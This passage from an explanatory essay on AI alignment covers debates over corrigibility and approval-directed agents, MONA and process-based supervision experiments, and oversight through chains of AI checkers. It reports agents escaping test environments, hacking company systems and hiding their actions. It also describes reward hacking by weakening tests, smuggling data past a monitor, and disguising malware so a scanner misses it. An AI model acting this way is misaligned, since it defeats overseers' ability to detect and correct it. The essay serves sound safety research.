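This shows only that the agent would have the ability. A system that can drive blue cars might still refuse to. Yudkowsky accepts this, and in item 9 he concludes that the builders of a safe system would have to run it when it was already able to kill everybody, and rely on its design to keep it from doing so.

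Yudkowsky doubts that training can produce such a design. When an AI has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. But nothing corrects a goal that matches the developers' wishes in every training case and departs from them elsewhere. He therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour. He compares training a powerful agent to accept correction with training a system that has learned arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The system might learn the exception, but he expects the exception to break down on unfamiliar problems.

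Ngo doubted that skill at science necessarily comes with the skills needed to seize power. He thought an AI as good as Einstein at science might be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world, because evolution did very little to adapt human brains to science and a great deal to adapt them to competing for power. An AI trained only on tasks lasting a few hours or days might analyse experiments brilliantly and still lose track of what it was doing over a month.

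Yudkowsky conceded that his view did not rule out a superhuman theorem prover with no wider goals. He thought science was more dangerous than mathematics because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments. He thought one of the more plausible lucky breaks would be an AI that could design nanotechnology without ever learning to think about people, but he did not expect it to happen.

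The machine-checked proofs of 2026 give each of them some support. A general-purpose model produced the proofs, so the skills turned out to be closely connected. But AI became extremely good at mathematics before any AI takeover, as Ngo had thought possible.

### Plans that correct their own course

Ngo also suggested an AI that writes plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky thought this would add little safety, because if an AI designs a DNA sequence that builds something lethal, it hardly matters whether the AI or a person sends the sequence to a laboratory. Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal in a system designing nanotechnology, and that the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished working out how to kill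 its operators.

Soares compared a powerful plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. To hit the target reliably, the plan needs ways to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it when it meets a mirror. People who switch the AI off are like fog, and people who change its aims are like a mirror. Developers want a plan that corrects for every disturbance except these human interventions. For example, an agent running a factory should find a new supplier when one fails and restart a machine that crashes, but it must not restart itself after the manager shuts it down.

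Shah agreed that plans with very large effects need this kind of reasoning, but saw no strong reason to expect the reasoning to serve a bad goal. He asked whether he or Yudkowsky, with much greater intelligence, could devise a plan to help an alien civilisation while letting the aliens correct it. Soares answered that he himself could but would not want to. Shah concluded that the danger requires a badly motivated planner. Soares largely accepted this, and said that a powerful planner that only produced correctable plans for reaching a given goal would solve most of the problem. He thought the hard part is getting a powerful AI to aim at that or at anything else the developers choose.

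MIRI's position is therefore more modest than the comparison with cars suggests. The useful and dangerous abilities may be inseparable, but a capable agent could still want to stay within approval. MIRI claims that developers using present methods are unlikely to produce such an agent. Soares applied this claim to the idea, central to Christiano's proposal, that approval could govern every step of an agent's thinking. He thought that people who really understood how minds work might be able to build an agent that thinks this way, but that ordinary training on many kinds of task would favour thinking organised around a goal.

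MIRI's own research gives some support to this pessimism. Its researchers tried and failed to describe mathematically an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown itself. However, they mainly studied agents that maximise a utility function, and Christiano had proposed a different kind of agent partly to avoid that problem. Shah thought that good behaviour on safe training tasks gives no strong reason to expect either good or bad behaviour on dangerous ones.

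### An AI that imitates a researcher

In late 2022, Soares discussed a more specific case with Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI ten years earlier. Karnofsky (2023) summarised their disagreement in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which Soares reviewed. Both agreed that developers would be in trouble if they pushed AI towards ever more ambitious work and trained it mostly on results. Such training would encourage an AI to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. It would also teach the AI to avoid terrible actions only where its overseers could catch it.

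Karnofsky therefore chose a simple training process that he considered much safer:

1. Developers build a model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 and train it to predict text.
2. This is assumed to make the model able, in principle, to do the work of today's best alignment researchers.
3. Developers use a small amount of reinforcement learning, perhaps ten episodes, to get it to act exactly as one particular researcher would.

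Karnofsky and Soares agreed that a fully faithful imitation of the researcher, whom they called Alice, would be safe. If the process had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, Karnofsky would think that people might get lucky with the first powerful systems, and that extra precautions could improve the odds. If the chance was 10% or less, he would think people needed a major advance in methods.

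Soares expected even this process to fail, because he thought "needle-moving" research requires repeatedly re-examining its purpose. An AI could learn by rote to analyse 1,000 of a network's artificial neurons the way people had analysed ten. But then it would reach a point that no example covered, where Alice would ask what the work was for and what else might achieve it. An AI without this habit might just analyse the first neuron again. Soares doubted that an AI could keep revising its research goals in this way without also revising its larger ones.

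A researcher who commented on the summary described doing this kind of thinking after spending several weeks trying to prove something that turned out to be false. The researcher then had to ask why the result had seemed useful and how else to get the same benefit. If developers ask an AI to work out how to keep AI systems correctable, and it finds that their definition is impossible to satisfy, asking the same two questions may lead it to settle on a loophole. The commenter still gave the argument much less weight than Soares did, because this kind of rethinking seemed less central to research.

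Soares also thought the AI would learn to pursue goals well before it learned to avoid terrible actions reliably. Human writing is full of people overcoming obstacles, and an AI has to understand this to predict what they will do. It has less need to understand why they behave decently. If Alice were kind, she would not murder a stranger for research money, but neither would she if she secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because murder would hurt her chances of doing so. The AI can predict her behavior correctly whichever explanation it believes. Later, in unfamiliar situations, it will notice if its methods stop working, but it may not notice if its values have drifted.

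Karnofsky replied that the AI needs only to avoid what he called pretty obviously unintended or dangerous actions, such as building and using a biological weapon, and he thought a realistic amount of training might teach it this. He also thought an AI might do excellent alignment research while being quite stupid in other ways and hardly reflecting on its goals. This second point may matter more, because Karnofsky said he would find reliable good behaviour much less plausible if he agreed with Soares about what research requires.

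Karnofsky's target looks much easier than teaching an AI all of human values. He could not define it simply, since making a poisonous chemical may be a crime in one place and ordinary work in another, but language models can already recognise many such differences. This only partly answers Soares, who expects a capable AI to know what people would object to but doubts that it will act on that knowledge.

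Soares was about 85% confident in his argument. He said this confidence came largely from playing a game against himself. One player describes how the AI might go wrong, the other describes training data that would have prevented it, and they continue until one has to say something far-fetched. Karnofsky could imagine someone who had studied the question closely becoming about 70% confident, but he did not trust Soares to have thought it through as well as Soares believed. The game is a good way to find possible failures but a poor way to estimate their probability, because the same person invents the moves and decides which are far-fetched.

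Karnofsky suggested observations that should change each of their minds:

- Soares should become less worried if AI did really useful alignment research with training methods much like those of the time, while it remained silly in some ways and showed little sign of reflecting on its goals. As a minimum, an AI might be the top contributor to a paper as impressive as the weaker ones on a list of notable alignment work.
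- Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AI was fairly often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but produced nothing comparable in alignment.

Soares could imagine clear signals of this kind but was less hopeful about getting one, because he considered much of what people call alignment research obviously hopeless. AI's work in mathematics has since passed the *Science* or *Nature* standard, so the test now depends on alignment research, and the two men might disagree about which papers in that field count.

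### Keeping the gap small

Christiano had given a different answer in an online exchange with Yudkowsky in 2017. He mostly agreed that people would lose control of an arbitrarily powerful learned system. But he argued that before they try to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. Training changes a neural network gradually, so the AI in training need never be much smarter than the best aligned AI available to help oversee it. Developers would have to preserve alignment through many small increases in ability, rather than add it suddenly to a system far more capable than they are.

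If this works, Yudkowsky can be right about red and blue cars and an agent can still stay within approval. On the invented scale used earlier, an agent at level 160 could probably fool an overseer at level 100. An agent at level 101 has the same general skill at getting round obstacles but very little advantage over the overseer. The danger depends on the gap in level between agent and overseer as well as on the agent's kind of skill.

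Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on amplification, guessed Yudkowsky would reply that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful, but that developers were unlikely to get one. Even the first AI in the series would need a learning process powerful enough to produce hidden aims. The long series of imitations would also probably be uncompetitive, so without unusual coordination somebody else would build the AI with an IQ of 200 directly.

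Christiano answered that the first AI in the series could be less capable than a human, like the systems that already existed, so anyone who thought the plan would fail at that stage should be able to say what those systems could not do. Shlegeris guessed that Yudkowsky would consider them too weak to help much without features such as attention, memory and planning, and would expect hidden aims to appear once developers added those features. Systems with these features now help with research, so Christiano was right that fairly early systems could be useful, but it is harder to tell whether they have hidden aims.

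In a survey of other people's alignment plans, Soares gives another reason why the gap might not stay small. He expects much of an AI's ability to come from outside training, just as modern people owe many of their abilities to culture and textbooks rather than their genes. This is his reply to an imagined defender who believes that each training step makes an AI slightly more capable and slightly better aligned. He thinks there will be a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities spread rapidly to new areas and its alignment does not keep up.

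An agent that writes notes and tools for its own later use, as some of today's agents do, can become more capable without further training. Christiano's reply can allow for this, but developers then have to measure what the agent can do with its notes and tools, and improve the overseer before the agent gets too far ahead. They may not have time if the agent improves this way within a few days.

### How agents behaved in 2026

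Companies now have agents that can get round some real restrictions. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the company's own systems during internal tests, and that some had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), agents escaped from restricted test environments, worked with other agents and tampered with company systems. Others cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The behaviour culminated in the July attack on Hugging Face that later alarmed Amodei. Two outside research firms published their own technical reports on the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, Fortune (2026) described new data showing that the agents' activity had been more widespread than people had believed.

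The incidents look a lot like what Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. The agents were far weaker than the systems that worry MIRI most, but they used general skills to get past restrictions, and some hid what they had done.

It is hard to tell how common such behaviour is. OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German-language coding forum and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits there. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI chose not to disclose this because it resembled incidents the company had already shared, and that OpenAI later said it was past time to define disclosure standards.

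The public record therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened during real use. Of these, 21 come from safety documents that Anthropic published with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that reports more will appear more often on the list, so the difference does not show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the list more relevant to ordinary use, but nobody can calculate a rate of misbehaviour from it without knowing how many tasks the agents did.

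These incidents also do not settle whether a capable agent can stay within approval, because developers did not train these agents on approval alone. Developers commonly reward agents for results too, such as code that passes a test. An agent rewarded whenever the test passes has a reason to tamper with the test, whether or not anyone would approve. Karnofsky and Soares both expected training on results to cause problems, and Christiano had warned about agents that pursue reward. The incidents would be stronger evidence against Christiano's view if similar agents behaved the same way after developers rewarded them only for steps an overseer approved.

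Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that some problems may first appear when an AI can see a realistic chance of defeating its developers. Good behaviour by today's agents would therefore be much less reassuring about an agent capable of defeating them.

A more useful experiment would compare two equally capable agents, one rewarded for results and the other for approved steps. Researchers began this work in 2025 with MONA, a training method that removes an agent's incentive to take a step merely because it will lead to more reward later.

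## Training on approval of each step: process-based supervision and MONA

Process-based supervision trains an AI on how good each proposed step looks to an overseer, rather than on the results. An agent trained this way gains nothing by tampering with a test unless the overseer would approve of the tampering. This method is also the closest researchers have come to building Christiano's approval-directed agent, so it gives some idea of how much ability an agent loses when every step has to look good to an overseer.

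### From Christiano to MONA

Ought, the group behind the relay experiments, argued for this kind of training in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), which gives most of the credit for the ideas to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Ought wanted AI to help with forecasts decades ahead, government policy and alignment research, where developers can't collect enough results to train on. It pointed out that people often trust work before they see any results. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

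Ought was less sure that developers would choose this method, because they can nearly always raise a system's score on a given measure by training all its parts together on the final result. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way had already replaced more structured ones.

Karnofsky, who also got the idea mainly from Christiano, had a different version. Ought wanted to limit the hidden computation between the steps that people check. Karnofsky would let an AI think for hours in ways nobody can follow, as long as it can't affect the outside world while it thinks. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, describes the proposal, which took him many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to understand:

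1. The AI thinks in a sealed environment, with no internet access or contact with people.
2. It proposes one step, such as sending a particular email.
3. For a small fraction of steps, an auditor scores the proposal before anyone carries it out.
4. Training uses the score to adjust only the thinking that the AI did since its previous step.
5. The step goes ahead and the AI starts thinking about the next one.

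The fourth point is the main safeguard. Suppose the AI flatters a manager in an email and gets a bigger budget a month later. Ordinary training would give the email credit for whatever the extra money achieved. Under Karnofsky's scheme, nothing that happens after the email can affect its score, so training does not reward the AI for quietly gaining influence.

In *MONA* (short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a formal training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The senior author, Rohin Shah, had taken part in the 2021 conversations with Yudkowsky and Soares. Byrnes asked in the comments on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post, *MONA*, whether this was the idea he had written about, and Shah said it was. Shah was fairly sure he had got it from Christiano or his blog posts, and also from Uesato, who had probably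 got it from Christiano. The other authors had learned of it from Shah or Uesato.

Shah also wanted to distinguish MONA from other methods that people call process supervision. Those methods score each step but may add up the scores over the whole task, so an agent can still get a higher total by taking an early step that makes it easier to cheat later.

### Why the cost might be infinite

An alignment tax is the capability, time or money that developers lose by building a system the safer way. Byrnes agreed that Karnofsky's scheme would stop training from rewarding small, unnoticed grabs for power. But he thought the tax would be very large and "potentially infinite" for an AI powerful enough to transform the world, meaning the AI might be unable to do anything significant.

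He asks readers to imagine writing an email while firmly believing that the world will end the moment before they press Send. Their boss will judge whether sending it would have been a good idea. The world doesn't end, but they believe the same thing about the next email and every one after that. Even a lazy employee knows that the recipient may reply and expects to see the boss next week, but the AI cares only about how its next step would look in an audit. The project therefore moves forward only if the auditor can tell useful steps from useless ones.

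Byrnes gives three cases where this could fail. In the first, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email a bolt supplier to ask at what temperature its factory tempers the steel. This may be an excellent question, but the auditor has not been working on the design and can't easily tell. Confirming that the question is reasonable would not be enough, because the AI could have proposed a thousand or a million similar steps. Only the audit gives the AI a reason to choose the step that helps, so the auditor has to be able to tell which one that is. Byrnes thinks this might require the auditor to redo much of the project.

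In the second case, the AI is working on a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It says it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit on laser intensity and proposes to buy the official safety standard for $225. But it may already know the answer. Training rewards proposals that look good, so the AI has no particular reason to be honest about its doubts.

Suppose a mistake about the limit would cost $10,000. If the AI has a 5% chance of being wrong, the document is worth up to $500 and the AI should buy it. If the chance is 0.1%, the document is worth only $10. An auditor who can't tell these situations apart has to give the proposal the same score in both. Training can teach the AI to ask for information the auditor thinks it needs, but Byrnes sees no way to teach it to resolve its own confusion.

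The third case is Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder but later recognised it as brilliant. AlphaGo could learn to play such moves because its training rewarded winning, regardless of what people thought of the moves. If human experts had scored each move in advance, training would have discouraged this one. Byrnes accepts that auditors with plenty of time and AI assistants would judge better, but he doesn't think they would recognise every good move.

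Byrnes's argument assumes that powerful AI will work somewhat like a human brain, learning what to do and what to want through reinforcement over its lifetime. He warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models, and that the alignment tax on the AI of 2023 might have been zero or negative. He also worries that he may have missed good replies to his argument.

The caveat weakens the first case most. A language model has already learned from human writing what engineers tend to ask their suppliers, so approval doesn't have to teach it this from scratch. The auditor may also have a written record of the project to consult. Shah gave a similar answer when a commenter suggested that MONA would produce steps that look good but achieve nothing. If a careless overseer approves a click on the menu while an agent is booking a restaurant, the overseer can later see the mistake in the history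 and approve going back. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. The Move 37 case doesn't depend on how the AI learns, because any method that scores steps by what people understand will undervalue good steps that they don't understand.

### MONA's objective

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent towards the action *a* that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …].

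Here *s* is the agent's situation, r(s, a) is the reward for the current step, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for later steps. E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA drops the later rewards and puts the overseer's forecast in their place:

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

The approval A(s, a) is how much the overseer expects the step to help with the rest of the task. The training is "myopic" because it ignores everything after the current step, but the overseer can look as far ahead as they like.

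Theorem 3.1 in Farquhar and colleagues' paper describes how MONA changes an agent's incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if doing so could raise the agent's score. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every state and reward until the end of the task.

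A MONA agent can therefore still gain by making a step sound better than it is. The theorem also covers only the incentives that come from training. An agent might stumble on a harmful sequence in which every step looks good, or it might have picked up long-term aims of its own. Byrnes thinks such aims are likely if the AI does a lot of hidden thinking. To predict how an audit will go, an AI has to form expectations about the future, and it may come to care about what it expects. Training would not remove these aims as long as they helped the AI do well in audits.

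### The coding and camera experiments

The experiments concern multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating in a way that needs at least two steps. In the test-driven development experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solve short programming problems. They told it to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have been too good for training to improve it. It worked in two steps:

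1. It wrote ten tests for the problem, and another copy of Gemini scored whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well.
2. It wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed.

One problem asked for a program that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, every test is correct, but a program that always answers "True" passes them all.

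Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds, which varied chance details such as the order of the problems. Ordinary training taught the agent to write tests that were correct but too easy, often all with the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate tests it had never seen. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Both agents received the same scores for each step. The only difference was that ordinary training also gave the tests credit for the reward the program earned later.

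In Camera Dropbox, a small grid game, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. Each score is worth 1 point and every other move loses 0.01 points. If the honest route takes five moves and the cheating route takes 15, the honest route earns 1 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.96 points and the cheating route earns 2 − 13 × 0.01 = 1.87, so ordinary training favours cheating. Under MONA, a first move towards blocking the camera loses 0.01 points and gets less approval than a move towards the hole, and the points it would bring later don't count.

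The main version of this experiment calculated the best behaviour directly instead of training a neural network. Farquhar and colleagues also trained networks, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast from their released data, which averages ten trials. Heath then replaced the exact approval with a learned version. He trained one simple model to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

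| Training | Did the intended task | Blocked the camera and cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with exact approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approval | 11.9% | 0% |

The last row seems to be a small example of the dilemma, with an agent that is safe and nearly useless. But Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might make the agent more useful or teach it to cheat. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the zero in that row is much less reassuring than the zero above it.

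A third experiment, on loan applications, showed the same pattern. Ordinary training taught the agent to smuggle forbidden information past a monitor, while MONA avoided this.

In the coding experiment, the MONA agent was safer and better at the real task, so the tax was negative. However, Farquhar and colleagues designed all three experiments so that the reward was flawed and cheating was easy, so the results can't measure how much performance MONA sacrifices when the reward is sound. A reader commenting on the blog post asked for tests on tasks that the researchers had not chosen for this purpose. Shah replied that the team had tried more realistic settings but had struggled to make even ordinary multi-step training work there, and that the core members had since moved on to other projects.

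### How much ability MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues concede Byrnes's point about AlphaGo, writing that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA" because its foresight surprised people. They consider this a reasonable trade-off where the reward may be wrong. In Go, the rules settle who has won, so a strange move that leads to victory is a good one. If an agent runs a business in a way nobody understands and reports excellent results, it may have found a brilliant strategy or a flaw in how people measure success, and people often can't tell which.

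The MONA paper also argues that MONA can exceed human performance. Appendix B.2 proves that an agent trained on an expert's forecasts does at least as well as an agent that copies the expert. Suppose a chess player in a hurry chooses move A half the time and move B half the time. If she then plays on as usual, she wins 60% of games after A and 50% after B, so she and an agent that copies her both win 55% overall. A MONA agent always takes the move with the better forecast, so it plays A and wins at least 60%. It can gain more by improving on her later moves in the same way.

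The proof assumes that each forecast of the expert's chances is correct if she plays the rest of the game herself. MONA can therefore beat an expert and still miss Move 37, because a move gets no credit for a brilliant continuation that the expert would never find. The result shows that approval can produce more than an imitation of the overseer, but it doesn't apply to the bolt-supplier case, in which the auditor can't make the forecast.

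*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states more generally that maximising total step reward is sure to give the best final result only if no action that leads to a worse result can earn as much as the best action. Scores for individual steps can break this condition. Applied to MONA, the condition means that the overseer doesn't have to forecast the exact value of every step, as long as they rank the best step first. Even this may be too hard in the case of the bolt email, which the overseer would have to rank above a million plausible alternatives.

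Developers can recover some of the agent's ability by changing who approves its steps and how. In the most cautious arrangement, overseers approve a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. Farquhar and colleagues think this is probably too strict and prefer to have overseers estimate how useful a step will be if the agent carries on, since judging a plan is usually easier than making one. An overseer can also delegate the forecast to a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen. This lets the agent use strategies the overseer couldn't follow, but the overseer then has to trust the forecasters. If approval depends on the results the agent actually gets, reward hacking can return.

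There is some evidence that training on approval adds ability. When a reader asked why the overseer should not choose the actions directly, Shah answered that true performance rose during training in both language-model experiments, so the trained agents were better than the initial ones. He acknowledged that the coding result was an imperfect test of whether an agent can become more capable than its overseer, because only the agent had instructions to program badly. MONA agents can also work faster than people and on a larger scale, and can propose a new strategy and explain why it should work. An overseer might have approved Move 37 if AlphaGo could have explained it convincingly, although asking for explanations also gives an agent more opportunity to mislead.

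Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of 2025 with MONA because those systems could do only limited harm, and recommended better monitoring first. They expected monitoring to become less reliable as agents improved. For example, an agent meant to make money might start sending ransomware, and a scanner might catch the malicious code. If developers use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary training, a capable agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would not learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't make the step look better to the overseer. OpenAI's agents have since broken into company systems and tried to hide what they were doing, so the case for accepting some loss of ability is stronger than it was in 2025.

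### Choosing the size of a step

Under MONA, developers decide what counts as one step, and their choice affects both the agent's safety and its ability. MONA doesn't limit how cleverly the agent can plan within a step to win approval. If the step is "send this email", the overseer can read the email, but if it is "run the company for a year", the agent could scheme for the whole year within that step and MONA would offer no protection.

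Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be no larger than people can judge accurately, and safely smaller than an agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. For a strongly superhuman agent, the largest acceptable step could be very small, and nobody knows how small. Even short steps leave some room for cheating. In the coding experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that simply listed the expected answer to every test. The researchers removed the incentive to do this by penalising long programs.

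Developers can also keep the steps small and let training count rewards a few steps ahead. A horizon of one step is MONA, and a horizon as long as the task is ordinary reinforcement learning. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally improved performance but made cheating more likely. Agents with less accurate forecasts needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate forecasts, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well and did not cheat.

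Looking further ahead does not always improve an agent's score. Farquhar and colleagues built a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. They still expect that, in most cases, longer horizons make agents more powerful and more prone to cheating.

### Step-by-step training on more realistic tasks

The closest comparison from 2026 concerns long research reports. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, trained language models to write one section at a time. Another AI scored each section on whether it followed the outline, fitted the text before it and addressed the question. Training adjusted each section using only its own score, much as MONA would, although the aim was better writing rather than safety. These are the results on a benchmark of research reports, with scores out of 100:

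| Model | Before training | Trained on a score for the whole report | Trained on each section's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.5 | 33.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.9 | 36.0 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.1 | 27.6 | 31.2 |

People who ranked the reports also preferred those from the models trained section by section. In a further test with Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues still scored each section separately but added the scores together for the whole report. The result was 34.2, so part of the gain came from preventing later sections from affecting the score of earlier ones, which is the same change MONA makes.

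Step size mattered here too. Qwen3-8B scored 34.3 with two sections, 37.0 with six and 33.6 with ten. Very long sections gave training too little information, while very short ones seemed to make the report less coherent. Developers who want small steps for safety may therefore have to accept worse work once the steps get too small.

The alignment tax was again negative in these experiments. But a judge can usually tell whether a section is good by reading it, and nothing unexpected happens between one section and the next. An engineering project is harder to judge step by step, because a step's value may depend on what people discover weeks later.

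Agents that write code and use tools are a better test of that difficulty. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared how a small model, Qwen3-4B, handled the same situations before and after training on final results. In coding tasks, training mainly made the model better at recovering from errors and keeping going. The trained version chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time, but this rose to 67.3% after the researchers inserted a mistake. It then went on to complete 38.5% of the tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version.

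This gives Byrnes some support. Agents can become more effective without their individual steps looking any better on average, and an overseer who checks a random sample of steps might miss the improvement. Approval might still teach the same skill, since an overseer could reward good recoveries after mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that exact scores for each step helped a lot in a simple game where a computer could calculate them. On a set of tool-use tasks, where they had no such scores, the methods they tried for estimating each step's value did about as well as training on results alone. Those methods used information about results, so this comparison did not test MONA.

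Developers have good reasons apart from safety to want feedback on each step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task research, explains that a single reward at the end becomes less informative about each step as tasks get longer. But developers can add feedback on each step without removing rewards for results. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) does this, with a judge that sees what happened after each step. This combination may produce more capable agents, but it gives up MONA's main protection. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary agents also received a score for each step, and they still learned to cheat.

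## Whether safety carries over along a chain of overseers

Developers who reward only approved steps still need someone who can judge those steps. If Christiano's chain of AI overseers is to fill that role, safety has to carry over in every round.

Suppose each round has a 95% chance of preserving safety if it starts from a safe system. The chance that five rounds all succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. At 99% per round, that chance rises to about 95%, and a 99% chance for the whole chain would require about 99.8% per round.

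Taking smaller steps may not help. If developers replace the five rounds with ten that are half the size, and each carries half the risk, the chance that safety carries over through all ten is 0.975¹⁰, or about 0.78, almost the same as before. If each carries a quarter of the risk, the chance rises to about 0.88. Christiano's case for keeping the gap between an AI and its overseer small therefore depends on the risk falling faster than the gap.

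These figures assume that nobody repairs a failure. A later overseer might notice and fix one, but an overseer that has inherited a fault has difficulty detecting it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that developers may reinforce an evaluator's blind spots if they revise it using outputs it selected earlier.

Slow drift is also easy to miss. Suppose each AI agrees with its predecessor on 98% of safety questions and the changes never cancel out. After ten rounds, the latest AI agrees with the first on only about 82%, though no comparison between consecutive AIs looked alarming. *SAHOO* (2026) therefore measures drift against the first model instead of the previous one. No one has a good estimate of how often a real training round preserves safety, and *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists long-run comparisons across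 successors as a research gap.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

Developers can try to make each round safer by adding checkers. If five checkers each miss 10% of faults, and their mistakes are independent, all five miss only one fault in 100,000. If they have exactly the same blind spots, all five miss the same 10% of faults, so the last four add nothing.

Copies of one model are probably close to the second case. They share internal settings and training data, so if one copy has never learned that a certain chemical is dangerous, none of them has. Different instructions and some randomness make their answers vary a little. Amplification uses such copies by design, so it faces this problem.

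Models from different companies are more varied, but their mistakes still overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If these trends continue, checkers will become less independent as their work gets harder.

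Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed from the other or contradicted it, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then *k* judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

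independent ones. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent mistakes would have led to fewer than one such case. People often disagree about these questions, so some of the 51 may not be clear mistakes. But the judges were also worth only about two votes in a separate test, where they had to pick the better of two answers.

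Suppose that correlation means the five checkers act as a single checker 39% of the time and independently otherwise. They would then all miss about one fault in 26, which is better than one in ten but far worse than one in 100,000.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

A chain could still work with imperfect overseers if each new AI learned what its overseer was trying to teach and ignored the mistakes. OpenAI researchers tested this with a small model in the overseer's place and a large model as the AI in training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did the following:

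1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and measured its accuracy.
2. The small model labelled new examples, including some wrongly, and the researchers trained the large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

(student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor).

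If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, and nearly 80% when training also encouraged it to keep its own answers where they differed from the labels. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer. This task is the closest of the three to an overseer's work, because developers use such predictions as the reward when they train chatbots.

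Burns and colleagues also tried a chain in which the smallest model trained a slightly larger one, and so on through two intermediate models to the largest. This helped substantially on chess puzzles, which had the clearest right answers and where training the largest model directly from the smallest had worked badly. In preliminary tests, the chain helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences, the task that matters most to Christiano's proposal.

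The student models also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues warned that a future AI might copy human mistakes more readily because it would predict human behavior very well. They also thought GPT-4 had an unfair advantage, since its training data already included people performing similar tasks.

A model can also be accurate without having good intentions. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raises the possibility that a strong model behaves well wherever its weak supervisor has knowledge and misbehaves elsewhere, so that the supervisor sees nothing wrong.

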